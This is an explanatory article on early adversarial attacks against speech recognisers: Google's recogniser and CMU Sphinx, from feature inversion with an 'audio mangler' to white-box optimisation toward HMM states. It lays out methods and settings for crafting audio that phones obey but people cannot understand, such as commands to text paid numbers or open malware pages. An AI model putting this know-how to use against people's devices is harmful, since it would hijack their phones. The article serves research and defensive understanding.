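# Early adversarial attacks on automatic speech recognition, from feature inversion to white-box attacks on open-source recognisers

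## How speech recognisers worked and what an attack on one is

An automatic speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. An adversarial attack on one is a sound that makes it output words that people nearby do not hear. Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups worked out how to make such sounds. The earliest were harsh noises that a phone recognised as commands. Later ones were slightly altered speech or music that still sounded like speech or music.

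Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) began this work by asking, in *Cocaine Noodles*, whether a machine could interpret a sound as speech while a person in the same room took it for some other noise. (The title comes from Google's recogniser, which often turned the spoken words "cocaine noodles" into "OK Google", the phrase that wakes its assistant.) In their example, a lift's loudspeaker plays an unrecognisable sound, and a passenger's phone, which is listening for commands, sends a text message to a number that charges the owner or opens a web page that installs malware. Assistants of the time did not check who was speaking, so owners relied on hearing a stranger's command and stepping in. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) also worried that a loudspeaker at an event, or a popular online video, could carry one such sound to many devices.

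Whether sounds like this exist depends on what a recogniser does with a recording, and above all on what it discards.

### From a waveform to thirteen numbers

A recogniser receives sound as a list of samples, commonly 16,000 a second, each a whole number for the height of the sound wave at one instant. Vaidya and colleagues divide the work that follows into four stages. Pre-processing cleans the signal, feature extraction summarises it, a model turns the summary into candidate texts, and post-processing ranks the candidates using grammar or neighbouring words.

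Pre-processing removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and drops stretches whose energy falls below a threshold. Vaidya and colleagues drew two conclusions from this. They gave up on commands that nobody could hear, because a filter of this kind would remove them. But the filter does not test whether a sound is intelligible, so any noise that is loud enough and lies in the voice band goes through. They therefore expected the victim to hear something and aimed only at keeping it from being understood. (Ultrasonic commands, which do escape the ear, are an attack on microphones, whose hardware can turn a signal above the range of hearing into one in the voice band before the recogniser's filter comes into play.)

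The arithmetic of feature extraction is easiest to follow in CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, whose settings Carlini and colleagues set out in full. Sphinx proceeds as follows:

1. It cuts the recording into frames of 410 samples, about 26 milliseconds, and starts a new frame every 160 samples, or 10 milliseconds. Neighbouring frames therefore share 250 samples.
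2. It weakens the low frequencies with a filter and fades out both ends of the frame.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the frame down into its frequencies, and keeps the squared size of the first 257 terms.
4. It adds these 257 values up in 40 bands and takes the logarithm of each sum. The bands follow the mel scale, a scale of pitch modelled on hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
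5. It applies a cosine transform to the 40 logarithms and keeps the first 13 results.

These 13 results are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. The cosine transform describes the curve of the 40 band values as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, so the first 13 terms hold the outline of the spectrum and lose its ripples. Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation for a frame x as one equation:

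MFCC(x) = C log(B ‖Ax‖²)

Here A stands for the filter, the fading and the Fourier transform, B for the sums over mel bands and C for the cosine transform. The squared size and the logarithm apply to each element separately.

A frame of 410 samples thus becomes 13 numbers. Because frames overlap, the reduction is better measured per second of audio, in which 16,000 samples become 1,300 coefficients, or about twelve samples per coefficient. Several steps discard information. Squaring removes phase, the timing of each frequency relative to the others, so turning a waveform upside down by multiplying every sample by −1 leaves its MFCCs unchanged. Summing over each band hides where in the band the energy lies. Cutting 40 values to 13 removes fine detail in the spectrum.

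For an attacker this loss is freedom. Suppose all the earlier frames are settled and the next one has to produce 13 given coefficients. The attacker can choose 160 new samples and has 13 equations to satisfy. With so many more unknowns than equations, a set of coefficients that one waveform produces will as a rule have a whole family of other waveforms behind it. (The equations are not linear, though, and the count does not guarantee that every list of 13 numbers is within reach once the previous frame is fixed.)

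These waveforms may all be intelligible to a listener. The upside-down one sounds just like the original. MFCCs are designed to imitate hearing, and Vaidya and colleagues point out that the bands pool neighbouring frequencies because people cannot tell them apart either. If the transform discarded exactly what the ear discards, two sounds with the same features would sound the same, and there would be nothing to exploit. But the engineers had a different aim, which Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* as dropping whatever is irrelevant to telling speech sounds apart. Listeners use more than that, for instance to judge whether a noise is a voice at all. The first attackers tested this difference by computing MFCCs from a spoken command with deliberately coarse settings, rebuilding a waveform from them (feature inversion),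 and checking whether the recogniser and human listeners still agreed.

Before looking for words, Sphinx also subtracts a running average from each coefficient, which evens out changes such as a louder or softer voice. It then appends estimates of how fast each of the 13 coefficients is changing and how fast that rate is changing, which makes 39 numbers per frame. The extra 26 add no new information about the recording, since Sphinx computes them from the coefficients of nearby frames. But because they depend on those frames, an attacker cannot choose each frame in isolation.

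### From features to text

The early attacks targeted three types of model. The oldest type, used in Sphinx, combines a hidden Markov model (HMM) with Gaussian mixture models (GMMs). A dictionary splits each word into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and the HMM gives each phoneme a beginning, a middle and an end state. The word "two" becomes a path of six states, three for the consonant and three for the vowel. Any state can repeat across consecutive frames, so the same path fits both slow and fast speech.

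For each state a GMM scores how well a frame fits. In Sphinx it is an average of eight bell curves, each with its own centre and spread in all 39 dimensions. If v₁, v₂, … are the frames' lists of 39 numbers and s₁, s₂, … is a path through the states, the path's score is a product over all frames t:

∏ Pr(vₜ | sₜ) · Pr(sₜ | sₜ₋₁)

The first factor is the GMM's score, and the second is the probability of moving from one state to the next. Trying every path would take too long, so Sphinx uses the Viterbi algorithm to work through the recording frame by frame, keeping only about the 100 best paths. The product has no term for whether the sound resembles a human voice. A frame scores well if its 39 numbers lie near the centre of one of the eight curves, whatever sound produced them.

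According to Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, GMMs were the state of the art for more than thirty years. The second design keeps the HMM but replaces the GMM with a neural network. As Hinton and colleagues explain, the network takes several neighbouring frames and outputs the probability of each HMM state given those frames. The decoder needs the likelihood of the sound given the state, so the system divides each output by how common that state was in the training data. An older GMM recogniser produced the training labels by matching known transcripts to their recordings and assigning a state to each frame.

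On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, a network with seven hidden layers cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%, using the same 309 hours of training speech as the GMM system it replaced. Kaldi, the open-source toolkit that researchers attacked in 2018, belongs to this family of recognisers.

The change also affected the features. GMMs work best with numbers that are roughly independent of one another, which the cosine transform produces, but neural networks don't need this independence. Hinton and colleagues report that on TIMIT, a small set of recordings for phoneme recognition, the best networks made fewer errors with the band values than with MFCCs. Google's network for voice input took 11 frames of 40 band values each. Such a system discards less than Sphinx does, but if its frames also advance by 160 samples, an attacker has only 40 equations to satisfy for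 every 160 new samples, which still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the audio.

The third design has no phoneme dictionary and uses a single network to convert the features into letters. This network is hard to train because a transcript gives the order of the letters but not when each one occurs. The usual solution is CTC, a training method that Graves and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*. Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. DeepSpeech's network receives 50 frames a second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter from a to z, the space, and an extra symbol called the blank, which stands for no letter.

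One symbol per frame makes an alignment, and two rules turn an alignment into text. First merge any symbol that repeats without a break, then delete the blanks. The alignment a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". The blank in the middle is what allows a double letter; without it "hello" would always shrink to "helo". The probability of a text is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it, and the probability of one alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities:

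Pr(text) = Σ (over alignments) ∏ (over frames) Pr(symbol in that frame)

An example with two frames and two symbols, "a" and the blank, shows how the sum works. In the first frame, the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. In the second, it gives each 0.5.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Resulting text | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | "a" | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| a | blank | "a" | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
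| blank | a | "a" | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| blank | blank | nothing | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

Three of the four alignments give the text "a", so its probability is the sum of theirs, 0.8, although no single alignment has a probability above 0.3. The CTC loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of this sum, here about 0.22. An attacker who wanted the recogniser to output nothing would have to change the sound to raise the probability in the last row and lower the total of the other three.

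Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, puts the number for 100 frames and 50 letters at almost 10⁴⁰, and explains the shortcut of merging alignments that have produced the same output by the same frame and continuing with their combined score. The result consists of sums and products, so it has a derivative with respect to every probability the network outputs. Engineers use that derivative to adjust the network. An attacker can instead leave the network unchanged and calculate the derivative with respect to the recording's samples, which is how the DeepSpeech attack works.

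A recogniser needs a decoder to turn the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, then merges repeats and deletes blanks. Beam search keeps a limited number of the best partial texts from frame to frame and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that produce the same text. The two methods can disagree, so an attack has to work against the decoder too. For example, if "a" had a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each of two frames, greedy decoding would choose two blanks and output nothing, even though the empty text would have a probability of 0.36 and "a" would have 0.64.

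The three designs are more closely related than they look. Hannun shows that CTC is a special HMM in which the blank is one more state and all permitted moves are equally likely. The designs also came into use in quick succession. According to Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, Google switched from GMMs to neural networks in 2012 and announced models trained with CTC in September 2015, a month after *Cocaine Noodles* appeared. CTC is still in use. Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*, use it to train small recognisers to imitate large ones.

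### New sounds and altered recordings

Researchers had already found ways to send voice commands to other people's phones. *Your Voice Assistant is Mine* (Diao et al., 2014) and a study by Jang and colleagues the same year showed that a malicious app could control a smartphone by playing commands or injecting synthetic speech. Kasmi and Lopes Esteves sent commands by radio to a phone's headset. The apps' commands were ordinary speech that anyone nearby could understand. Other researchers studied attacks on image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues added a little specially designed noise to pictures, and the classifier confidently mislabelled images that looked unchanged to people, as Hugh Zhang recounts in The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018). Zhang gives the example of a picture of a snail that a Google classifier labels a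 mitten.

The first attacks on speech differ from this image result in which inputs the attacker may use. In the general form given by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker has a recogniser f, a command y and a set A of permitted sounds, and must find a sound x in A for which f(x) = y. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, A is the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech, so any noise will do. A hidden command is thus, in the words of the slides for their talk, "noise to humans, but speech to devices".

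The other kind of attack adds a small signal, the perturbation, to an existing recording, the carrier, to change its transcription. Here A contains only sounds close to the carrier. Carlini and Wagner make the same distinction when they say that earlier hidden commands required new audio and could not modify existing audio. They compare hidden commands to images that resemble nothing but that a classifier labels with high confidence.

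The attacks of 2015 and 2016 did not use the small perturbations usually associated with adversarial examples. Vaidya and colleagues started from a recording of the command itself and tried to make it sound as unlike the command as possible while the recogniser could still recognise it. Research on hidden commands continued after perturbation attacks appeared. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) still work with audio that noise obscures for people but that a machine transcribes correctly.

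Hidden commands and perturbations require different evidence. A bystander will hear a hidden command and may well wonder about it, so showing that it is hidden requires listeners who try to make out the words and fail. With a perturbation, the bystander hears the carrier, a sentence or a song, and listeners are needed to judge whether anything seems wrong with it. But a perturbation's size can be measured, and it is easy to report that instead of running a listening test.

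### The terms of an attack

A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, which for Sphinx include the centre and spread of every bell curve. A black-box attacker can only submit sound and read the output. The white-box attacker can use derivatives to compute how each sample affects the score and improve thousands of samples together, whereas the black-box attackers of 2015 and 2016 adjusted a few settings by hand, submitted the result and tried again. Even in their black-box attack, Carlini and colleagues assumed that the unknown system extracted its features with something like MFCCs, which was a fairly safe guess at the time.

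A targeted attack succeeds only if the system outputs the phrase the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack needs only a wrong output. Untargeted attacks on images can do harm, since any wrong label for a stop sign is bad. With speech the error is usually trivial, such as Carlini and Wagner's example of a recogniser that spells "sentence" as "sentense". They count an attack as a success only if the whole transcript matches the target exactly. Some studies are less strict, so success rates are hard to compare across papers.

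In an attack over the line, the recogniser receives the sound as a file, exactly as the attacker computed it. In an attack over the air, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, which adds distortion from both devices, echo from the room and any background noise. Vaidya's lift only works over the air. Carlini and Wagner state that they assume an attack over the line.

For the size of a perturbation, researchers use decibels, a logarithmic scale of ratios. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation δ with the largest sample of the carrier x:

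relative distortion = 20 log₁₀(max |δ| / max |x|)

At −20 decibels the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the carrier's, at −40 it is a hundredth, and each further drop of 6 decibels roughly halves it. Carlini and Wagner admit that the measure may not be perfect. When the peaks are the same, it doesn't distinguish a single click from a continuous hiss, or a perturbation under a loud chord from one in the pause after it. Measurements in a room also use decibels, but they give either loudness on a fixed scale or the ratio of the command to the background noise, and neither measures relative distortion.

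Word error rate is the standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes. It is the number of words that the output substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If "turn on airplane mode" comes out as "turn off airplane", there is one substitution and one omission in four words, a rate of 50%. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%. In attack papers, the meaning of the rate depends on which transcript counts as correct. A high rate against what the speaker really said shows that the attack disrupted the recogniser, while a successful attack has a low rate against the attacker's phrase. A low rate can still be misleading, because a single wrong digit in a long command to text a paid service sends the message to the wrong number.

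## Distorted voice commands against Google's recogniser, 2015 and 2016

Vaidya and colleagues knew little about the internals of Google's recogniser, which ran on remote servers, but they could test their distorted commands through a public interface that accepted a sound file and returned transcriptions.

### Rebuilding a command from its features

The attacker feeds a clean recording of the command to a program that Vaidya and colleagues call an audio mangler. The mangler carries out the feature inversion by computing MFCCs with the attacker's settings and building a new waveform from them alone.

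For both halves of this job the group used a Matlab toolbox by Dan Ellis of Columbia University. As Ellis explains in *PLP and RASTA (and MFCC, and inversion) in Matlab*, he included the inversion so that people could listen, crudely, to what such features capture. His routine *invmelfcc* (2005) works backwards through the computation:

1. It removes a weighting that the toolbox applies to the coefficients.
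2. It reverses the cosine transform and the logarithm, which gives one energy value for each mel band. The coefficients that the attacker dropped count as zero, so the curve across the bands comes out smoother than the original.
3. It spreads each band's energy over the frequencies inside that band.
4. It takes white noise, a hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, and shapes it frame by frame to match this spectrum.
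5. It reverses the filter that weakened the low frequencies at the start.

The fourth step changes the sound most. A spoken vowel consists of evenly spaced frequencies, and listeners hear their spacing as the pitch of the voice. In the rebuilt sound, the vowel is a hiss, a little like a whisper, that is loud at roughly the right frequencies. Ellis tried the procedure on a pop song and called the result "pretty weird sounding". The strokes of a triangle near 6 kHz had widened into a band of noise from 6 to 8 kHz.

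Vaidya and colleagues adjusted four settings. The defaults below come from Ellis's *melfcc* (2005), the routine that computes the coefficients.

| Setting | Default | What it controls | Effect of a coarser value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window length | 25 ms | The stretch of sound treated as unchanging | Short events, such as the burst of a "k", blur into their surroundings |
| Step | 10 ms | The time from the start of one window to the start of the next | Fewer snapshots per second, so quick changes go missing |
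| Number of coefficients | 13 | How closely the coefficients follow the outline of the spectrum | Neighbouring peaks merge, and vowels differ mainly in their peaks |
| Number of bands | 40 | How finely the mel scale divides the spectrum | Each band is wider, and its energy spreads over more frequencies |

The group changed one setting at a time, listened to the result and submitted it to Google. The interface returned up to five transcriptions with a confidence value for each, or an error if it recognised no words. The group compared these with the transcription of the undistorted recording and narrowed each setting by hand to a range in which the recogniser could still transcribe the command but people had trouble understanding it. They did not publish the final values.

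One would expect such a range because the recogniser discards pitch and fine spectral detail anyway. If the mangler removes them first, the recogniser loses little, but a listener loses some of the cues that help to identify a sound as a voice and follow it. Filling in with noise does not make speech unintelligible by itself, since people can understand whispers, so the settings also have to be coarse.

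Research on hearing gives a rough idea of how coarse the settings must be before people stop understanding the speech. Noise-vocoded speech resembles the mangler's output. A vocoder divides speech into frequency channels, tracks how the loudness rises and falls in each, and imposes those changes on white noise. In a pilot test reported in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues, 2013), listeners identified 68% of single words with eight channels, 17% with four and 3% with two. Earlier work had found speech with 16 channels perfectly intelligible. Human understanding therefore falls sharply within a fairly narrow range of settings, and the attacker has to find a point in that range where the recogniser still works. The comparison is approximate because the vocoder does not blur the timing as a long window does, and the listeners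 heard single words rather than sentences.

The recogniser also fails if the mangler's settings are much coarser than the recogniser's own, because they remove information that the recogniser uses. The method doesn't guarantee that people will stop understanding a command before the recogniser fails, so the attacker has to test each command.

### The 2015 experiment

Vaidya and colleagues tested five commands: "OK Google", "open xkcd.com", "show facebook.com", a command to call an eleven-digit number, and "send text to 1234567890 how are you doing". Each of the four authors recorded all five. They targeted Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, on a Samsung Galaxy S4. The phone lay on a table about 30 cm from a pair of speakers, in a large, fairly quiet room with around 50 decibels of background noise. All five undistorted commands worked in this set-up.

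Two of the authors then listened to about 500 distorted candidates each and picked 105 in total. They narrowed these down using feedback from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, favouring those the workers found hard to understand. Every remaining candidate triggered the right action on the phone. This shows that such sounds exist and work through a loudspeaker at close range. It gives little indication of how often a distorted command works, since the paper doesn't report how many times the group played each one or how many they had to discard.

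To measure human understanding, the group had Mechanical Turk workers transcribe clean and distorted commands. Each worker heard four clips, each of a different command, and could do the task only once. Workers earned 11 cents per transcription, plus 5 cents if it was correct.

The score was the phoneme edit distance divided by the number of phonemes in the true command, which makes commands of different lengths comparable. A pronouncing dictionary turns both the worker's answer and the command into phonemes, and the edit distance is the smallest number of phonemes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get from one to the other. A perfect answer scores zero, an empty answer scores one because every phoneme is missing, and a long wrong guess can score more than one.

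For the clean "OK Google", more than 95% of the workers had a score of zero. For the distorted version the median was one, so at least half of the workers did no better than if they had written nothing. Their guesses included "cookie coo coo", "ho he ho ha" and "the people all", though a few wrote "okay google". Many of the wrong answers keep some of the rhythm and vowels but get the consonants wrong, as one would expect from blurring short bursts of sound.

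Listeners understood more of the longer commands. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that the context and length of these commands gave listeners clues. Many workers who heard the distorted text-message command still wrote "send text to" followed by all or most of the digits, and went wrong only at the end, where "how are you doing" became "thank you" or "right away". Hiding only the end does little for an attacker, because a phone owner who hears a strange voice say "send text to" and a number has heard enough to be alarmed.

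Scores for the telephone number are harder to interpret because people also had trouble with the clean recording. The paper prints all 81 answers for the undistorted call, and only two contain all eleven digits. Most workers heard the three fives as "one five five" or "one four five". Only the gap between clean and distorted versions can therefore be attributed to the attack, and this gap was smaller for the call and the text message than for the other commands.

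Vaidya and colleagues argue that their test favours the listener. Workers could replay a clip as often as they liked, perhaps on good headphones, and earned money for getting it right, whereas a passenger in a lift hears the sound once and isn't expecting it. This is a fair point about deciphering the words. However, choosing the clips that workers did worst on exaggerates how hard they are to understand, because some will have scored badly by chance. The paper does not separate the answers used to choose clips from those used to score them. Workers were also told that the clips came from human speech, so the test cannot show whether a passenger would have taken the sound for a voice.

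### The 2016 rerun

The first part of *Hidden Voice Commands* repeats the attack under harder conditions. Carlini and colleagues, who included all four researchers who wrote the 2015 paper, used the same mangling program and described the procedure as a loop. The attacker makes the settings finer if the recogniser gets a candidate wrong, and coarser if the recogniser gets it right but a person can also understand it. The loop ends when the recogniser gets a candidate right and a person can't understand it. The starting recording can come from a speech synthesiser, so that nobody can identify the attacker by voice.

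Google had meanwhile moved to its CTC models. Sak and colleagues describe these as recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment of the recording to the next, and say that Google added artificial noise and echo to the training data to make the models more reliable in noisy places.

The experiment took place in a conference room of about 12 by 6 metres with office furniture. The speakers that played the commands were on a table about three metres from the phones. One phone was again a Galaxy S4, and the other was an iPhone 6 with the Google Now app, so both used Google's recogniser. Eight loudspeakers in the ceiling played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. In the main test the commands reached the phones at a median of 88 decibels against 73 decibels of background noise. At this signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, the commands had about 32 times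 the power of the noise.

The group tried three phrases, playing each version of each phrase 40 times. Mechanical Turk workers again wrote down what they heard, this time for $1.80 per task and 20 cents for each correct answer, and no worker heard both versions of the same phrase. The scoring differed from 2015. Four authors judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command, without knowing whether the worker had heard the clean or the distorted version. "Activate airplane functionality" would count as understanding "turn on airplane mode". Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

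| Command | Phones, clean | Phones, distorted | People, clean | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The attack's success varied by command, although the averages in the last row suggest moderate success across the board. The results for "OK Google" matched the theory. People understood the distorted command about a quarter as often as the clean one, while the phones recognised 38 of 40 distorted versions and 36 of 40 clean ones, which is no real difference. Distorting "turn on airplane mode" made it considerably harder for both phones and people to recognise, though the effect on people was larger, and the attack failed altogether with "Call 911".

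The second row also depends on how answers are scored. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis with phonemes, counting an answer as understood if its edit distance from the command was less than half the command's length. By that measure 47% of workers understood the distorted "turn on airplane mode", twice as many as in the table. The figure for "OK Google" hardly changed, at 24%. Evidently a fair number of workers caught many of the longer phrase's sounds but not its meaning. Carlini and colleagues prefer their own judgement of meaning because they think the meaning would alert an owner, but a listener who catches half the sounds of a sentence also knows that somebody is speaking.

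An attack on a sleeping phone needs two commands in a row, "OK Google" to wake the assistant and then the harmful command, so a bystander has two chances to notice. If the two commands succeed independently at the rates in the table, a phone would wake and switch to airplane mode in about 43% of attempts.

These rates apply to a noisy room. With little background noise, the phones often recognised the distorted commands at least 80% of the time, and each command worked perfectly in at least some conditions. Success generally rose with the signal-to-noise ratio, but in a few cases it fell. Carlini and colleagues suspect the drops occurred because they used the median noise level, which doesn't reflect a sudden burst of noise at the wrong moment.

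### Why "call 911" failed

Carlini and colleagues chose this distorted "call 911" from their candidates because they believed it was unintelligible, but nearly everyone who heard it understood it. People did slightly better with it than with the clean version, though that may well be chance, since the comparison is between 65 transcriptions and 81. The phones recognised the distorted command in only 16 of 40 trials.

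Their main explanation is priming, the influence of what people already know on what they hear. Attackers who follow the loop have to judge whether a stranger would understand a candidate, but they already know what it says, so they can't hear it as a stranger would.

Seeing the text first strongly influences how clear degraded speech sounds. Sohoglu and colleagues asked 19 people to rate the clarity of noise-vocoded words. Listeners rated a word as clearer when the matching text appeared on a screen shortly before the sound than when they saw a row of x's, even if the speech was otherwise completely unintelligible. The text helped much less when it appeared after the word. *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses* (Corcoran, Perera and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect for whole sentences. Participants heard each degraded sentence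 twice and in between saw the correct text, a different sentence or a row of hash signs. The sentence became much clearer on the second hearing only after the correct text.

These experiments confirm that attackers should not trust their own ears, but the expected mistake would seem to be the opposite of the one made with "call 911". Attackers who know the phrase should hear it too clearly, and so reject candidates that would have fooled a stranger. For priming to explain the "call 911" result, the attackers must have overcorrected, for instance by assuming that they could make out the words only because they knew them. This is possible, but Carlini and colleagues do not say whether it happened.

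They also offer a second explanation, which fits the direction of the error better. The workers were all American citizens, and "call 911" is so familiar in the United States that they may already have been primed for it. Vaidya and colleagues suspected a similar effect in 2015, when more people correctly guessed Facebook than the much less popular xkcd. If familiarity is the cause, the best-known commands are the hardest to hide. "OK Google" is a counterexample, since it was also a familiar phrase in 2016.

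Whichever explanation is right, the remedy is to test the audio on listeners who don't know the phrase. Carlini and colleagues say that they should have run several rounds of crowdsourcing until they found a candidate that workers could not understand, and that any attacker could do the same. Priming also affects demonstrations. When Abdullah and colleagues put samples of their own hidden commands online in 2019, they withheld the text so that reading it would not make the audio understandable to reviewers. Priming would probably affect victims as well, since someone who has once read on the phone's screen what a noise meant may well recognise it the next time.

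### Range, effort and the choice of target

The 2015 paper raised the possibility of broadcasting hidden commands over hundreds of metres with an acoustic device of the kind used to address crowds. In the 2016 tests, however, the phones no longer detected speech when the loudspeaker was more than about 3.5 metres away or when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 5 decibels. Carlini and colleagues guessed that Google had designed the recogniser to ignore distant sounds. Ceiling speakers in a lift or an office are still within range, as is a video playing next to the phone.

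The commands were also loud, at 88 decibels compared with around 60 for normal conversation. Vaidya and colleagues had argued that people are used to unidentified electronic noises and almost always ignore them, but neither study tested this on people who were busy with something else. *DolphinAttack* (2017), which introduced ultrasonic commands as an alternative, criticises the earlier sounds for remaining audible and conspicuous. Google Now also answered commands aloud, so Vaidya and colleagues proposed adding a burst of noise to the attack, timed to drown out the reply. They assumed that the owner was not looking at the screen.

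Making a command took a lot of manual work, because the recogniser's replies didn't show which setting to change or by how much, and people had to listen to hundreds of candidates. The published commands are the best they found. To test a defence in the 2016 paper, the group also used the same technique to distort thousands of recorded sentences, without selecting the results by ear. Google's service transcribed about 42% of these correctly, with no background noise and counting the best of up to five transcriptions for each.

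Both studies attacked only Google's recogniser. Vaidya and colleagues thought it very likely that their method would work on others, because it relies only on the use of MFCCs. The 2016 results offer some support for this, since the method still worked after Google had replaced its models. But the group had tuned new candidates for the new recogniser, so the results do not show that a sound made for one system would work on another. Neither study tried the attack on Siri, Cortana or Alexa, as the iPhone test used Google's app.

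## A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, 2016

The distorted commands that worked on Google's recogniser came from trial and error. In the second half of *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini and colleagues avoided this by attacking CMU Sphinx, whose inner workings are public. Their program started from the text of a command rather than a recording, and computed, a few samples at a time, a sound that Sphinx would transcribe as that text.

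### What the attacker knew

A white-box attacker can run Sphinx as often as necessary while preparing the sound. The attack relies on knowing how Sphinx computes its features, which bell curves it uses to score them, and what its pronunciation dictionary contains.

Sphinx reduces each frame to 13 MFCCs and then extends them to 39 numbers by estimating how the coefficients change over time. If xᵢ is the list of 13 coefficients for frame i, the extended list is

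yᵢ = (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₂ − xᵢ₋₂, (xᵢ₊₃ − xᵢ₋₁) − (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₃))

An attacker can look up this formula. The CMUSphinx documentation page *DeltasFeatureExtractor* describes it in words, and *_1s_c_d_dd.py* (Huggins-Daines, 2006) gives the same subtractions in a few lines of code.

Suppose one coefficient takes the values 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 9, 8 in seven consecutive frames, and the current frame is the middle one, with the value 8. The coefficient's estimated rate of change is 9 − 3 = 6, so it is rising. The estimated change in that rate is (8 − 5) − (9 − 2) = −4, so the rise is slowing. Both estimates use frames that come after the current one. An attacker who builds a sound from beginning to end has not yet chosen those frames, which is the main complication of the attack.

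The centres and spreads of the bell curves describe the sounds that Sphinx associates with each part of a phoneme, so they can replace a recording of speech. Carlini and colleagues thought that an attacker could easily reconstruct the dictionary.

Sphinx can also use a grammar file that restricts which words may follow one another. The group left it out, so any word could follow any other with equal probability. This made the attack harder, because Sphinx could output many more wrong phrases.

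Full knowledge of the recogniser is a strong assumption, but it is realistic for products that use Sphinx. Carlini and colleagues gave as examples Jasper, an open-source personal assistant, and the voice commands of the Gnome desktop. They thought the attack would probably work on such programs but did not test any. They also cited research showing that an attacker can often query an unknown model, use its outputs to build a copy and attack the copy, though they did not try this with speech.

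### Matching the features of a spoken command

The group's first idea was to repeat the black-box attack using Sphinx's known settings. Without having to guess the settings, an attacker can search directly for samples that produce the desired coefficients.

The search minimises the error

f(x) = Σ zⱼ (MFCC(x)ⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here x is a frame of samples, y is now a list of 13 target coefficients, and the sum runs over those 13. The weights z set the importance of each coefficient. If they all equal 1, the error is the squared distance between the frame's coefficients and the target coefficients.

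The program finds suitable samples by gradient descent, which is possible because every operation in Sphinx's feature extraction has a derivative. It starts with some frame, computes how the error would change if each sample were slightly higher or lower, moves all the samples a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. The method can get stuck where every small step increases the error, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues found that this always happened, but the solutions were still good enough for their purposes.

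The program works through the command from the first frame to the last. In the first frame it can choose all 410 samples. In each later frame it keeps the 250 shared samples fixed and searches for the best 160 to add.

The results were no better than those of the black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues do not analyse why, but the choice of target is a likely cause. If the target coefficients come from a spoken command, a sound that reproduces them also reproduces the outline of the speaker's spectrum, every hundredth of a second and at the speaker's own pace. The experiments with noise-vocoded speech showed that listeners can understand speech from such an outline even when noise replaces the voice. More accurate inversion does not solve this problem and could even make the command easier to understand.

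### Aiming at states instead of features

Two changes made the commands unintelligible. First, Carlini and colleagues gave up the fixed sequence of coefficients, because many different sounds fit the same path through the HMM states. Instead, they converted the phrase into phonemes and the phonemes into states, then looked for any sound that would lead Sphinx through those states in order.

This gives the attacker more freedom in every frame. A recording supplies only one list of coefficients to aim at, but any list close to the centre of one of a state's eight curves will match the state. The program can also pick a different curve in each frame. Since a state's curves cover different voices and pronunciations, the resulting sequence may combine versions of a sound that no single speaker would produce in succession.

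The second change was to shorten the phonemes. In ordinary speech a phoneme may last a dozen frames, or about 120 milliseconds. The group tried to use only four frames for each phoneme. The minimum is three, one for each of the phoneme's states.

An HMM allows this because of how it represents time. At each frame, the path either stays in its current state or moves on, with fixed probabilities. If the probability of staying is 0.75, a path stays in the state for four frames on average, but the most likely duration is one frame, with a probability of 0.25. The probability of exactly four frames is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.11. The model does not represent the time that a tongue needs to move from one position to another, so it does not penalise a phoneme for being too short for anyone to pronounce.

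The 26 numbers that describe change do impose some limit. They are calculated from seven frames, which always span at least two phonemes when each phoneme lasts four frames. Sphinx's curves come from speech at normal speed, where the surrounding frames often belong to the same phoneme. This may be one reason some words needed more than four frames per phoneme.

People are more sensitive to speed. According to *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, earlier studies found that listeners understand moderately accelerated speech perfectly but that their performance falls sharply at higher speeds. In *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, average intelligibility was 99.8% for sentences at 6.6 syllables a second and 41.9% at 15.6, where individual listeners ranged from 12.5% to 84.4%.

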